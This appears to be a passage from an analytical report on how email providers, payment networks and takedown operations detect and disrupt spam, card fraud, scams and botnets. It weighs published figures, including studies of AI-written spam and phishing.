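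These figures measure compliance more than spam. The count of unauthenticated messages falls when a shop corrects its settings, and also when a spammer starts signing messages. Over a year, 265 billion messages is about 725 million a day. Even if all of them had been spam, they would have equalled only about 5% of the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages Gmail was blocking daily.

The rules may still have made filtering easier. On Metro's figures for 2006, 26% of legitimate mail and 60% of spam lacked authentication, so its absence was weak evidence of abuse. If only 1% of legitimate mail lacked it while the figure for spam stayed at 60%, missing authentication would be 60 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Google could bring about such a change because businesses need to reach Gmail users and Google controls access to their inboxes. A company that could only watch the same traffic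 would not have that power.

### How much gets through

SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted Google's claim that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives almost the same volume, nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeats the 99.9% figure for phishing and malware.

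If these numbers are right, up to about 15 million unwanted messages reach inboxes each day. That is a remarkable result for a service of Gmail's size, and email would probably be unusable without similar filtering. But it is weak evidence about the effect of AI. Google claims only to block "more than 99.9%", so the true rate could have fallen from 99.95% to 99.91%, letting 80% more spam through, and the claim would still be true. Google also has to estimate how much spam it missed, and it knows least about the messages that neither its filter nor its users recognised as spam.

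The volume of spam a provider blocks is also a poor measure of its skill at filtering. It rises when spammers send more copies and falls when someone shuts down a network that sends them, even if the filter stays the same.

Most importantly, the percentage gives every message equal weight, however much harm it could do. Suppose one unwanted email in a million, or 15,000 a day, is a carefully written request for a fraudulent bank transfer. Gmail could miss all of them and its success rate would fall by only 0.0001 percentage points.

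### How much spam AI writes

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measured how far attackers had adopted language models. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, examined hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

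Nobody can know for certain whether a person or an AI wrote a given email, so the researchers used ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a dividing line. They assumed that people had written almost everything sent before then, and counted any earlier email that a detector attributed to AI as a false positive. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with language models, to learn how often they missed AI text. All three detectors showed a steady rise in emails attributed to AI after ChatGPT's release.

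Hao and colleagues used the most precise of them to estimate, conservatively, that AI had written at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. Their estimate for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, was at least 14%. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests the difference arises because these attacks require precision. They usually target one senior person, such as a chief financial officer.

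The AI-written emails were more formal and sophisticated than those written by people and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of one another, which Barracuda interprets as attackers testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. Hao told Columbia's news service that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their writing and had not changed their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

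Barracuda had detected every email in the sample, so AI authorship did not make spam undetectable. But the sample can't show whether AI made spam harder to detect, because it excludes the spam that Barracuda missed. Suppose the filter catches 99% of human-written spam but only 90% of AI-written spam. If AI wrote 51% of the caught messages, as the study found, it would have written 53% of all the spam sent and 92% of the spam that got through. The same 51% share is equally compatible with a filter that catches both kinds equally well, in which case AI would have written only 51% of the missed spam.

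In direct tests, SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, mistook up to 74% of spam reworded by a language model for legitimate mail, compared with at most 0.4% of spam reworded using a dictionary. Phishing emails that AI wrote specifically to evade filters also got through on real campus networks in 99 of 100 attempts. These results suggest that AI weakens filters that depend on wording. They are much less informative about a provider that receives a million versions from the same few domains, because a batch of 100 messages gives reputation and clustering systems little data.

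### Targeted impersonation

Business email compromise also leaves the provider with little evidence. A fraudster may send one short message, from a genuine webmail account or a colleague's hacked account, asking whether the recipient can make an urgent payment. Each layer of defense that works against bulk spam then has less to examine.

| Layer | Bulk spam | Business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
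| Authentication | Exposes forged domains | Passes, if the account is real |
| Reputation | Poor, or absent for a new domain | Good, because it belongs to the webmail provider or the hacked company |
| Learned rules | Links, attachments, sales phrases | Perhaps only a polite request |
| Clustering | Thousands of similar messages | One message, or a handful |
| User reports | Many, some of them early | Perhaps one, after the money has gone |

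If a fraudster emails ten finance directors and a provider with 30% of the traffic serves three of them, the provider can expect only 0.3 reports, even if one recipient in ten complains. It would have to recognise the message as fraud with almost no evidence from other users' mail.

Language models may be able to detect phishing by reading emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms in a test on 381 emails. Newer models should do better. A small company could run such a check on its own mail, so this defence depends little on seeing traffic across many users.

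The test was too small to establish that the false positive rate is low enough for everyday use. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, zero false positives would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 80 false alarms daily, probably far more than its number of real attacks.

AI also makes targeted mail cheap enough to send in bulk. In the same spear-phishing experiment, researchers used software to gather information online about 101 people and then emailed them. Among recipients of fully automated emails, 54% clicked a link, the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found a smaller effect among 7,700 participants, with personalised emails almost tripling the click rate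 of generic ones at minimal cost. Both experiments measured how people responded to the messages, not how many messages would have passed a large provider's filter.

Personalisation removes much of the repeated wording that clustering could use. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared pairs of emails that language models wrote for the same person from social media posts. On average, 20% to 23% of the words that appeared in either email appeared in both. Emails to different people might have even less in common. A personalised campaign could still reuse a domain, a link or a sending server, which the fraudster has to pay to replace.

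The higher response rate helps scammers afford to replace banned accounts. In the earlier example, an account cost $2 and each message earned a cent, so the scammer needed 200 messages to break even. If payments tripled along with clicks, 67 would be enough, and banning the account after 100 messages would no longer make it unprofitable.

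## Payment networks and card fraud

Many phishing emails that get past a mail filter are meant to obtain a card number or a bank transfer, so payment companies get another chance to stop the fraud. They also learn more from victims than email providers do, because people often ignore spam but most will complain when a stranger spends their money.

### One card payment

Suppose a woman in Leeds orders a £900 phone online with a Visa card. The shop sends her card details to a payment processor, a company such as Stripe that handles card payments for merchants. The processor sends a payment request through the shop's bank to the card network, Visa, which passes it to the issuing bank, the bank that gave her the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns to the shop by the same route.

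Visa computes a fraud score while a payment request is on its way to the issuing bank. According to PaymentsJournal, an AI model on Visa's network checks hundreds of pieces of data from the transaction for more than 500 "risk attributes" in about one millisecond. Visa (2024) adds that the model uses two years of account history and scores 65,000 transactions a second. The issuing bank combines the score with what it knows about its customer and decides whether to approve the payment.

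Card companies keep most of the details secret, but the attributes cover some familiar questions.

| Feature | What a model might ask | Who is well placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Card history | Does she usually spend this much online? | Issuing bank, network |
| Merchant | Have criminals recently used other stolen cards at this shop? | Network, processor |
| Device | Has this phone or laptop just tried other people's cards? | Processor |
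| Location | Did someone use the card in a Lisbon shop ten minutes ago? | Issuing bank, network |
| Speed | How many payments has this card attempted in the past hour? | Issuing bank, network |

The merchant feature benefits most from pooling. CU Times (2013) reported that Visa's network could identify suspicious activity at one petrol station and take it into account for every payment made there. A card with a clean history could therefore get a worse score because of activity on other people's cards. A small bank might have no other customers who used that station, so it could not have detected the problem from its own data.

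A bank also has a commercial reason to avoid false positives, which the card industry calls false declines. In a study that PaymentsJournal cites, 51% of cardholders who experienced one paid with another card.

### Chargebacks as labels

If a thief ordered the phone, the woman will probably see the payment on her statement and dispute it. Her bank can then take the money back from the shop through a chargeback. The chargeback also labels the payment as fraud, so a model can learn from everything the operator recorded at the time, including the device, the amount and the card's recent history.

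Chargebacks are better labels than spam reports, but they can arrive weeks after the payment, so the newest kinds of fraud are always underrepresented in the training data. Some chargebacks are also wrong. In "friendly fraud", customers dispute payments they made themselves. The payment company Adyen told American Banker that this is a growing concern.

A declined payment never produces a chargeback, so the operator may not learn whether it stopped a thief or the card's owner. It can estimate how often it declines legitimate payments by approving a small random sample of those it would normally decline, but some of them will be fraudulent.

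### Card testing

Criminals buy stolen card numbers in bulk, but the owners cancel many of the cards before the criminals try to use them. According to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, criminals find out which cards still work by running scripts that try to make payments with large numbers of cards or save them to a customer account. Some also guess card numbers, a method known as enumeration.

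Suppose a criminal tries 10,000 stolen cards once each, with small payments spread evenly over 1,000 online shops.

| Observer | Attempts it sees |
|---|---|
| One shop | 10 |
| A bank that issued 1% of the cards | 100, each on a different customer's card |
| A processor that serves 20% of the shops | 2,000 |
| A network that carries 40% of the cards | 4,000 |

Ten small payments in a morning, a few of them declined, look normal for a small shop, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for two thousand similar payments from new customers within an hour, with far more declines than usual.

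Criminals who test stolen cards can't easily avoid being seen. To learn whether a card works, they have to get an answer from the issuing bank, so each test leaves a record with the companies that carried the request. Spreading the tests over several weeks would make them less conspicuous, but more owners would cancel their cards in the meantime. AI can write the scripts and invent plausible customers, but the criminals still have to send at least one request per card.

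Card testing is hard to label because many tests are declined or are too small for the card's owner to notice. Stripe said that card networks provided no labels for it, so the company had to develop its own. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes how Stripe then used the labelled transactions to retrain its models quickly. Stripe also limited how many requests its systems would accept in a short period, which required no knowledge of what card testing looks like. That limit alone blocked nearly 40 million card-testing transactions in less than a year.

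### What Stripe and Visa report

In 2025 Stripe announced a foundation model for payments, a large model that it trained on tens of billions of transactions and could adapt to several tasks. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, told The Stack that it wasn't obvious that the methods behind language models would work for payments. Payments come in sequences with recurring structures, as words do, but they have fewer grammar-like rules.

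The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a podcast interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, explains that the model considers each payment alongside recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant. The model raised the detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement calls this a 64% increase and says it applied to attacks on large businesses.

This is Stripe's own figure, and the baseline is Stripe's previous system. A detection rate also means little without the false positive rate. Still, the comparison suggests that seeing all the traffic was not enough by itself. Stripe already saw all the traffic on its own service when its detection rate was 59%, so most of the improvement probably came from a better model, which pooled data made possible.

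Visa makes similar claims. *Minute by minute*, an Axios text sponsored by Visa, describes a score for card-testing attacks that the company trained on more than 15 billion transactions and that takes 20 milliseconds to compute. The text says the score cut false declines by 85% but gives no starting rate, so false declines could have fallen from 20 per 1,000 payments to three, or from two to 0.3.

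Visa also estimates that its main scoring system prevents about $25 billion of fraud a year. The estimate assumes that, without the system, the payments it helped banks decline would have succeeded. But banks have their own models, which would have caught some of that fraud. If a thief tries a stolen card five times, counting all five attempts would also exaggerate the loss that Visa prevented.

These figures don't show whether card testers gave up or went to other processors. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, found in its *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* that card testing flourished in 2025 with the help of industrial-scale criminal services.

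### The long-run record

The share of card spending lost to fraud is a better measure of overall success than the performance of one tool. The table uses figures from *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), by the trade publication Nilson Report; *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, by the British banking trade body UK Finance; and *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*, by the Australian payments industry body AusPayNet. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority (EBA) report jointly on the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

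| Cards | Source | Earlier fraud rate | Latest fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Nilson Report | 6.58 cents per $100 in 2023 | 6.43 cents in 2024 |
| UK | UK Finance | 8.4p per £100 in 2016 | 5.7p in 2025 |
| EEA | ECB | 3.3 to 3.4 cents per €100 in 2023 | 3.3 cents in 2024 |
| Australia | AusPayNet | 7.8 cents per A$100 in the year to June 2024 | 7.2 cents in the year to June 2025 |

The organisations count fraud differently, so the trend in each row is more reliable than comparisons between rows. None of the rows shows a surge in the rate of card fraud since language models became widely available. Total fraud can still grow as people use cards more. *Card Fraud Losses Hit New High*, from FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, puts losses across Europe at a record €1,692 million in 2025.

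In the British series, which is the longest, losses fell by a third as a share of card spending but by only 4% in total, from £618 million to £595 million, which implies that card spending grew by about 40%. The number of cases doubled to 3.8 million, and the average loss per case fell from about £340 to £158. Banks and card companies seem to have reduced what a criminal can earn from each stolen card, and criminals have responded by using more cards.

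British banks and card companies also stopped a larger share of attempted card fraud. On UK Finance's figures, they prevented 69% of it by value in 2025, compared with 61% in 2016. That is a real improvement if they measured attempts consistently, but it combines the effects of network scores, banks' own models and better authentication. The Nilson Report's publisher likewise credits AI with the industry's best fraud models yet, but lists chips, PINs, encryption and tokenization alongside it. (Tokenization replaces a card number with a substitute that is of little use to anyone who steals it.)

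Comparing the United States with the rest of the world helps separate visibility from these other causes. On the Nilson Report's figures for 2024, fraud cost about 10.2 cents per $100 on US cards and 5.1 cents on cards from elsewhere. Visa and Mastercard operate in both places, so a difference in network visibility is unlikely to explain a rate twice as high. The Nilson Report's *Issue 1276* (2024) points to online payments, the category with the highest risk. No US regulation requires merchants to use extra security for these payments, and most US merchants don't take part in the current system for authenticating them. Shoppers in most other countries also enter a PIN when they pay in stores.

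### How chips moved fraud online

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every swipe, so a criminal who copies it has a working duplicate. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card and uses it to produce a new code for each transaction, so a thief who records one code can't use it for the next payment. This protection doesn't depend on the card network having a fraud model.

UK Finance attributes the decline in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to the adoption of chip cards, first in the UK and then in other countries. Losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals still copy the magnetic stripes on British cards, but they typically use the copies in countries that haven't fully adopted chips.

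Remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online, by phone or by mail order, cost £423.5 million in 2025, or 71% of British card fraud losses. In the EEA, remote payments accounted for about 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud by value. The fraud rate was 13 times as high for remote payments (0.091%) as for payments in person (0.007%).

This is the clearest example of displacement in card fraud, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Online shopping was growing anyway and would have attracted criminals even without chip cards. By 2016, counterfeit cards accounted for only 6% of British losses, so much of the shift had already happened. Later savings from chips were too small to offset much online fraud.

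To make remote payments harder to abuse, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments since 2020. Customers must give two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. EBA (2025) reports that card fraud rates were 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the requirement doesn't apply. Authentication probably explains only part of this gap, because criminals choose the merchants with the weakest checks. But card networks carry payments on both sides of the boundary, so seeing the traffic was not enough to equalise the rates.

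Criminals adapted again by tricking people into revealing their codes. UK Finance says they use the codes to make one-off purchases or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. The extra step seems to have limited what they can take. The average value of a remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled.

### When the customer makes the payment

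In authorised payment fraud, the criminal persuades a customer to send the money. In Britain the customer usually sends it by bank transfer, known as an authorised push payment. The customer logs in from their own phone, at home, and passes every identity check, so a system that looks for impostors has very little to detect.

| Evidence | Thief with stolen card details | Deceived customer |
|---|---|---|
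| Device and location | Often new | The customer's own |
| Identity checks | The thief must steal a code or avoid the check | The customer passes them |
| Speed | Often many attempts in a short time | Perhaps a few payments over several months |
| Recipient | Usually a shop | An account the customer wants to pay |
| Complaint | Often within weeks | Sometimes years later |

UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a real person or company but sends the money to a criminal's account. For example, a home buyer may receive an email with false bank details for their solicitor. The bank can compare the name the buyer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn them if they don't match. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the person or company they meant to pay, but that payee is fraudulent, such as a fake investment firm.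 The names match, and a victim who trusts the firm will probably ignore any other warning.

Malicious redirection fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while losses to malicious payee fraud rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Some of those scams began years earlier, because victims of investment and romance scams may not realise what has happened until long after the first payment. Scammers also often start with small payments, which make later, larger ones look more normal.

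Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that UK losses from authorised fraud rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell 2% to £343.5 million. Authorised fraud now makes up 48% of the total, compared with 35% in 2020. The trend is the same in continental Europe, where the ECB and EBA found that manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of fraudulent credit transfers by value in 2024, up from 65% the year before.

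Other companies may have seen the deception that the bank missed. In the first half of 2026, 58% of British cases began on online platforms and another 16% on telecommunications networks.

### AI-written scams and cloned voices

A well-written scam message persuades more customers to hand over a code or make the payment themselves, which moves fraud towards the cases where transaction data is least useful. AI could therefore weaken the payment industry's defences even if it doesn't make stolen cards harder to detect.

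It is hard to tell how far this has happened, because UK Finance classifies authorised fraud by the type of scam, payment and channel, none of which shows whether the criminal used AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links the rise in British losses to AI, and the timing fits. BioCatch, a security company that sells software to detect scams, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Writing in UK Finance's report, it described AI as a way to refine and scale such attacks.

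If cloned voices were already causing large losses, those losses should be most visible in scams where the caller impersonates someone the victim trusts. British losses to criminals posing as bank staff or the police were £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020, and losses to most other kinds of impersonation also fell to their lowest level in that period. Telephone banking fraud more than halved to £7.9 million, and UK Finance says that software that recognises customers' voices remains effective there. Some of the fall is because people use telephone banking less.

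These figures suggest that voice cloning had not overwhelmed British banks by the end of 2025. They are weaker evidence about AI in general, because purchase, investment and romance scams all reached record highs, and language models are well suited to the long conversations that romance and investment scams require.

AI also helps criminals steal card details, but the network has a better chance of noticing this kind of theft. The Nilson Report describes criminals using AI to make near-perfect copies of real shops' websites, which offer bargains and collect the card details of anyone who tries to buy. The criminals may then spend the victims' money at the real shop. Suppose 200 cards used at one new website are all later used for fraud. A bank that issued 1% of those cards would see two of them, while a network that carried 40% would see 80 and could trace the thefts to the site.

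### Sharing data about receiving accounts

The criminal behind an authorised scam often receives the money through a money mule, someone who lets criminals move funds through their bank account, knowingly or not. If ten people at ten banks pay the same mule, each sending bank sees one customer pay a new recipient, while the receiving bank sees ten strangers pay an account that quickly empties. An operator that processes transfers between banks could also see where the money goes next.

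Sharing this information could help banks identify scams more accurately. Suppose one transfer in 50,000 is a scam, which is close to the ECB's figure for all fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. If the sending bank's model catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest transfers, only about 1.6% of the transfers it flags are scams. Suppose banks also share a list of accounts that victims have recently reported, and 30% of scam payments go to a listed account, compared with 0.01% of honest payments. If the two signals are independent, about 98% of the transfers that the model flags and that go to a listed account are scams.

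But requiring both signals would catch only 24% of scams. Most of the others go to accounts nobody has reported yet, so criminals have an incentive to replace their mules often. AI may make this easier. BioCatch reports that criminals use deepfakes and synthetic identities to pass checks when they open accounts, and that reported mule activity rose 16% in 2025.

British banks already share some of this information. A secure platform lets a victim's bank open a case immediately and alert the bank that received the money, which UK Finance says greatly increases the chance of freezing it. UK Finance's intelligence unit reported that 12,438 money mules were disrupted in 2025. Its members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records, but it associates these with savings of only £4.9 million, which is about £5 per record and less than 1% of authorised losses. The estimate may miss the value of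 deterring criminals or closing accounts early, but it gives little reason to think that sharing in its present form has greatly reduced fraud.

A report that arrives an hour after an instant transfer may be too late, because the mule can send the money on within minutes. To stop a first payment to a new mule, banks would have to recognise the account before any victim complained. In the EU countries with comparable data, the number of fraudulent instant transfers grew by 175% between 2022 and 2024, while the number of all instant transfers grew by 98%. Fraud fell, however, as a share of the value sent by instant transfer.

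## Botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of infected machines that one controller can use to send spam, steal passwords, flood websites with traffic or disguise where an attack comes from. Takedowns target this network, whereas spam filters and fraud models stop abuse one message or payment at a time and leave the attacker's equipment in place. Because a takedown happens on a known date, researchers can compare abuse before and after it, which makes takedowns a good test of whether operators can use what they see to achieve a lasting reduction in harm.

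An infected machine, or bot, regularly contacts a control server for instructions, and several companies carry or host part of that contact. These companies include domain registries, which run the directory for an ending such as .com, and registrars, which sell domain names.

| Operator | What it can see of a botnet | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Which of its customers contact a known control server, and how much they send | Encrypted instructions; bots on other networks |
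| Hosting company | The control server and the addresses that connect to it | The controller's location, if they connect through other machines |
| Registry or registrar | When someone registered the server's domain, and under what name | Which machines have the malware |
| Software maker | The malware itself, on machines that run its security tools | Machines without those tools, or where the malware has switched them off |

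A software maker can recognise a botnet's malware without knowing whose machine it is on. An internet provider knows the customer's name and address but may see only an encrypted connection to a server it has no reason to suspect. Large takedowns are therefore usually joint operations.

### How a takedown works

Investigators first identify the control servers. They run the malware on an isolated machine, record every address it contacts, and take its code apart to find backup addresses. They need to find nearly all the servers, because one surviving server can send every bot a new list of addresses. In November 2008 two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large spam botnets. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of spam sources, reports that another network, Telia, then carried McColo's traffic for a few hours, and the bots started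 sending spam again.

Investigators may also need legal authority, which police can get through warrants and companies through lawsuits. Microsoft has repeatedly persuaded US courts to issue seizure orders before the defendants learn of the case, since a warning would give them time to move. Some takedowns don't need a court. McColo's network providers disconnected it after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation, as Clayton recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009).

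On the agreed day, hosting companies disconnect the servers or hand them over, and registries change the directory entries for the botnet's domains so that they lead to a sinkhole, a server run by defenders. The bots keep contacting the same domains, and the sinkhole records their addresses but sends them no instructions.

Sinkhole counts are rough estimates. An infected laptop that gets a new internet address every day looks like seven machines in a week, while 50 infected computers that share one office address look like one.

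Finally, the owners have to remove the malware. The sinkhole's operators send the infected machines' addresses to internet providers, which can identify the customers and warn them. Until the malware is gone, anyone who regains control of the domains also regains the bots. Some owners can't remove it. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) describes malware that sits in the built-in software of Android TV boxes and reinstalls itself when the box restarts.

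### How controllers prepare for seizure

Malware with a domain-generation algorithm regularly calculates a new list of domain names, usually from the date. The controller runs the same calculation and registers one name in advance, while defenders have to block or register all of them. Srizbi, one of the botnets with control servers at McColo, used this method as a fallback. The security firm FireEye registered the upcoming names for about two weeks, then stopped because of the cost. Srizbi's controllers registered the next ones and recovered their bots.

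Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, took the method much further. Its early versions generated 250 names a day. A version from March 2009 generated 50,000, and each machine tried 500 of them. If the controller holds *k* of the day's names, the share of machines that reach one is about

*1 − (1 − 500/50,000)^k = 1 − 0.99^k*

A controller who registers one name reaches 1% of the machines. If defenders block 99.9% of the list, 50 names remain, and a controller who registers them all reaches about 40% of the machines in a day. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, could attempt to block so many names only because registries in dozens of countries cooperated. Once the defenders had worked out the algorithm, however, they knew every future name and could register some for their sinkholes.

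A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server. Each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes on instructions, which the controller signs with a secret key so that nobody else can issue them. Defenders can still join the network, collect the bots' addresses and fill the bots' lists with false entries, as an international operation did to the GameOver Zeus botnet in 2014. That takes more work than disconnecting a hosting company. DV Hardware's *Spam levels back to 94 percent of all e-mail* reports evidence that spammers were building peer-to-peer botnets after McColo's closure.

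### What happened after six takedowns

Estimates of how much spam fell after McColo was disconnected range from 5% to 90%, partly because companies measured it at different points. Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. It suspected that the low estimates came from companies that counted spam after blocklists had already removed most of the botnets' mail.

Clayton found a similar pattern at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some of them, the provider rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist. The number of these emails it discarded fell from up to 900,000 a day to about 50,000 after the disconnection. Mail from blacklisted senders also fell by more than spam as a whole. Much of the spam that disappeared had been easy to block, so the amount people received probably fell by less than the headline figures suggest.

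*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) shows that spam returned to its earlier volume. DV Hardware reports that spam grew by about 1.2% a day in early 2009, which would cancel a 60% fall in 77 days if the growth compounded.

The Conficker Working Group largely kept the botnet's controllers from using it, but the cleanup of infected machines went badly. Six years later, sinkholes were still receiving connections from about a million of them.

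The takedown of Rustock, a spam botnet, is the clearest success. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order and, with US marshals, seized the botnet's control servers from hosting companies in several American cities. The security company Symantec measured a drop of about a third in global spam, and Rustock never recovered.

In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that spread other criminals' malware. That April, German police used the botnet's update system to remove Emotet from infected machines. But it returned in November because another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on new machines.

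Operation Endgame, a series of police actions coordinated by the EU agency Europol, began in May 2024, when police seized more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains. A second round a year later targeted DanaBot, malware that steals banking details. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) says that the rebuilt version used addresses on Tor, an anonymity network. No registry controls those addresses, so defenders can't redirect them as they would an ordinary domain.

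Also in May 2025, Microsoft and several police forces seized or blocked about 2,300 domains belonging to Lumma, a service that rents out password-stealing malware. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* quotes the developer as saying that the authorities twice wiped the main server's disks, including the backups, but couldn't physically seize the server because it was outside their jurisdiction. Lumma's operators then moved most of their domains off Cloudflare and relied more on Russian hosting companies, so the takedown also left Cloudflare, a cooperative operator, able to see less of Lumma's activity.

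| Takedown | Size | Immediate effect | Recovery | Source of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Controllers for over 500,000 bots | Spam down about 60% | Four to five months | Security analysts; Spamhaus; Google's spam data |
| Conficker, from 2009 | Several million addresses | Controllers lost most use of it | None, but about a million machines still infected in 2015 | Sinkhole counts |
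| Rustock, 2011 | About 1 million machines | Spam down by about a third | None | Microsoft; Symantec |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million machines in under ten months | Activity stopped | Ten months | US Justice Department; security researchers |
| DanaBot (Endgame), 2025 | Over 300,000 machines | Activity stopped | Six months | US Justice Department; ThaiCERT |
| Lumma, 2025 | 394,000 machines in two months | Slight dip in accounts targeted | One to two months | Microsoft; Trend Micro |

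The botnet sizes aren't directly comparable, because some are counts of machines connected at one time and others are counts of every infection over several months. Trend Micro's figures cover only its own customers, but CyberInsider reports that Bitdefender, another security company, also found Lumma spreading globally again.

### Controlled evidence from attacks for hire

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the takedown. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, has collected better evidence on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working, and a month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20. Some booters use botnets. Others send small, forged requests to badly configured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. The centre runs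 decoys that look like these servers and record the attackers' intended victims.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used the decoys' records to model weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

*log(expected attacks) = a + b × week + seasonal effect + c × D*

Here *D* is 1 in the weeks after an intervention and 0 otherwise, so an intervention multiplies expected attacks by *e^c*. For the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018, *c* was −0.393, a fall of about 32% in expected attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to two later waves of seizures, shown in the last two rows of the table.

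| Intervention | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| UK court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet; other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
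| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | −39% | About 6 weeks |
| FBI seizes 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Vu and colleagues checked the 2022 result against another set of decoys, alerts from a network-security company's customers, and booters' self-reported totals. All three sources showed a significant fall, although the company's alerts showed it only for the type of attack that booters favour. Overall, they put the reduction at 20% to 40%.

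These estimates may still overstate the effect of the takedowns. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below their model's prediction, then matched them with police actions, which can make a chance dip look like an effect. Attacks also often fall around Christmas, when the FBI made its two largest seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 2022 figure as an upper bound. They also say recovery from the 2018 seizures took about six weeks, not ten. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the 2018 seizures using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction.

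Differences between countries make chance alone a less likely explanation. After police seized Webstresser, attacks on Germany and Poland fell by 29%, while attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%. Collier and colleagues think the rise was retaliation against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The 2022 seizures hurt individual booters much more than they reduced attacks. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks still recovered because the two largest booters survived and new, smaller ones opened. Because this displacement happened within a single market, an operator that counted only visits to the seized sites would have judged the takedown very successful.

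Booter operators also got better at recovering from seizures. In May 2023 the FBI seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. The median time between registering a new domain and getting the site working fell from eight hours to two. Namecheap, an American registrar that cooperated with the seizures, had sold 82% of the domains in the first wave but 54% in the second.

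### Residential proxy networks

A residential proxy network rents out home internet connections, so its customers' traffic seems to come from ordinary households. Some device owners agree to share their connection for money. Many others unknowingly bought a TV box with malware on it or installed an app with hidden proxy code.

These networks weaken one of the easiest ways to link abusive requests, which is by IP address. An attacker who tries 100,000 passwords from one server is easy to block. If the attacker rents a network of two million devices, every attempt can come from a different home, using only 5% of the network. Blocking an IP address may also cut off the household that uses it. The same method works against a bank, a mailbox provider or an AI company. Whittaker (2026) writes in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* that even large internet providers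 know the networks exist but can't see them well.

In January 2026 Google took legal action to remove the domains that controlled IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google also shared intelligence about the proxy code and had Play Protect, Android's built-in security software, remove apps that contained it. Google said its actions cut the number of devices available to the network by millions.

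Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google saw more than 550 groups it was tracking use IPIDEA's addresses in a single week. Google could recognise those groups despite the proxies, but a company that saw only one attack from one home address would have had much less chance of recognising the attacker.

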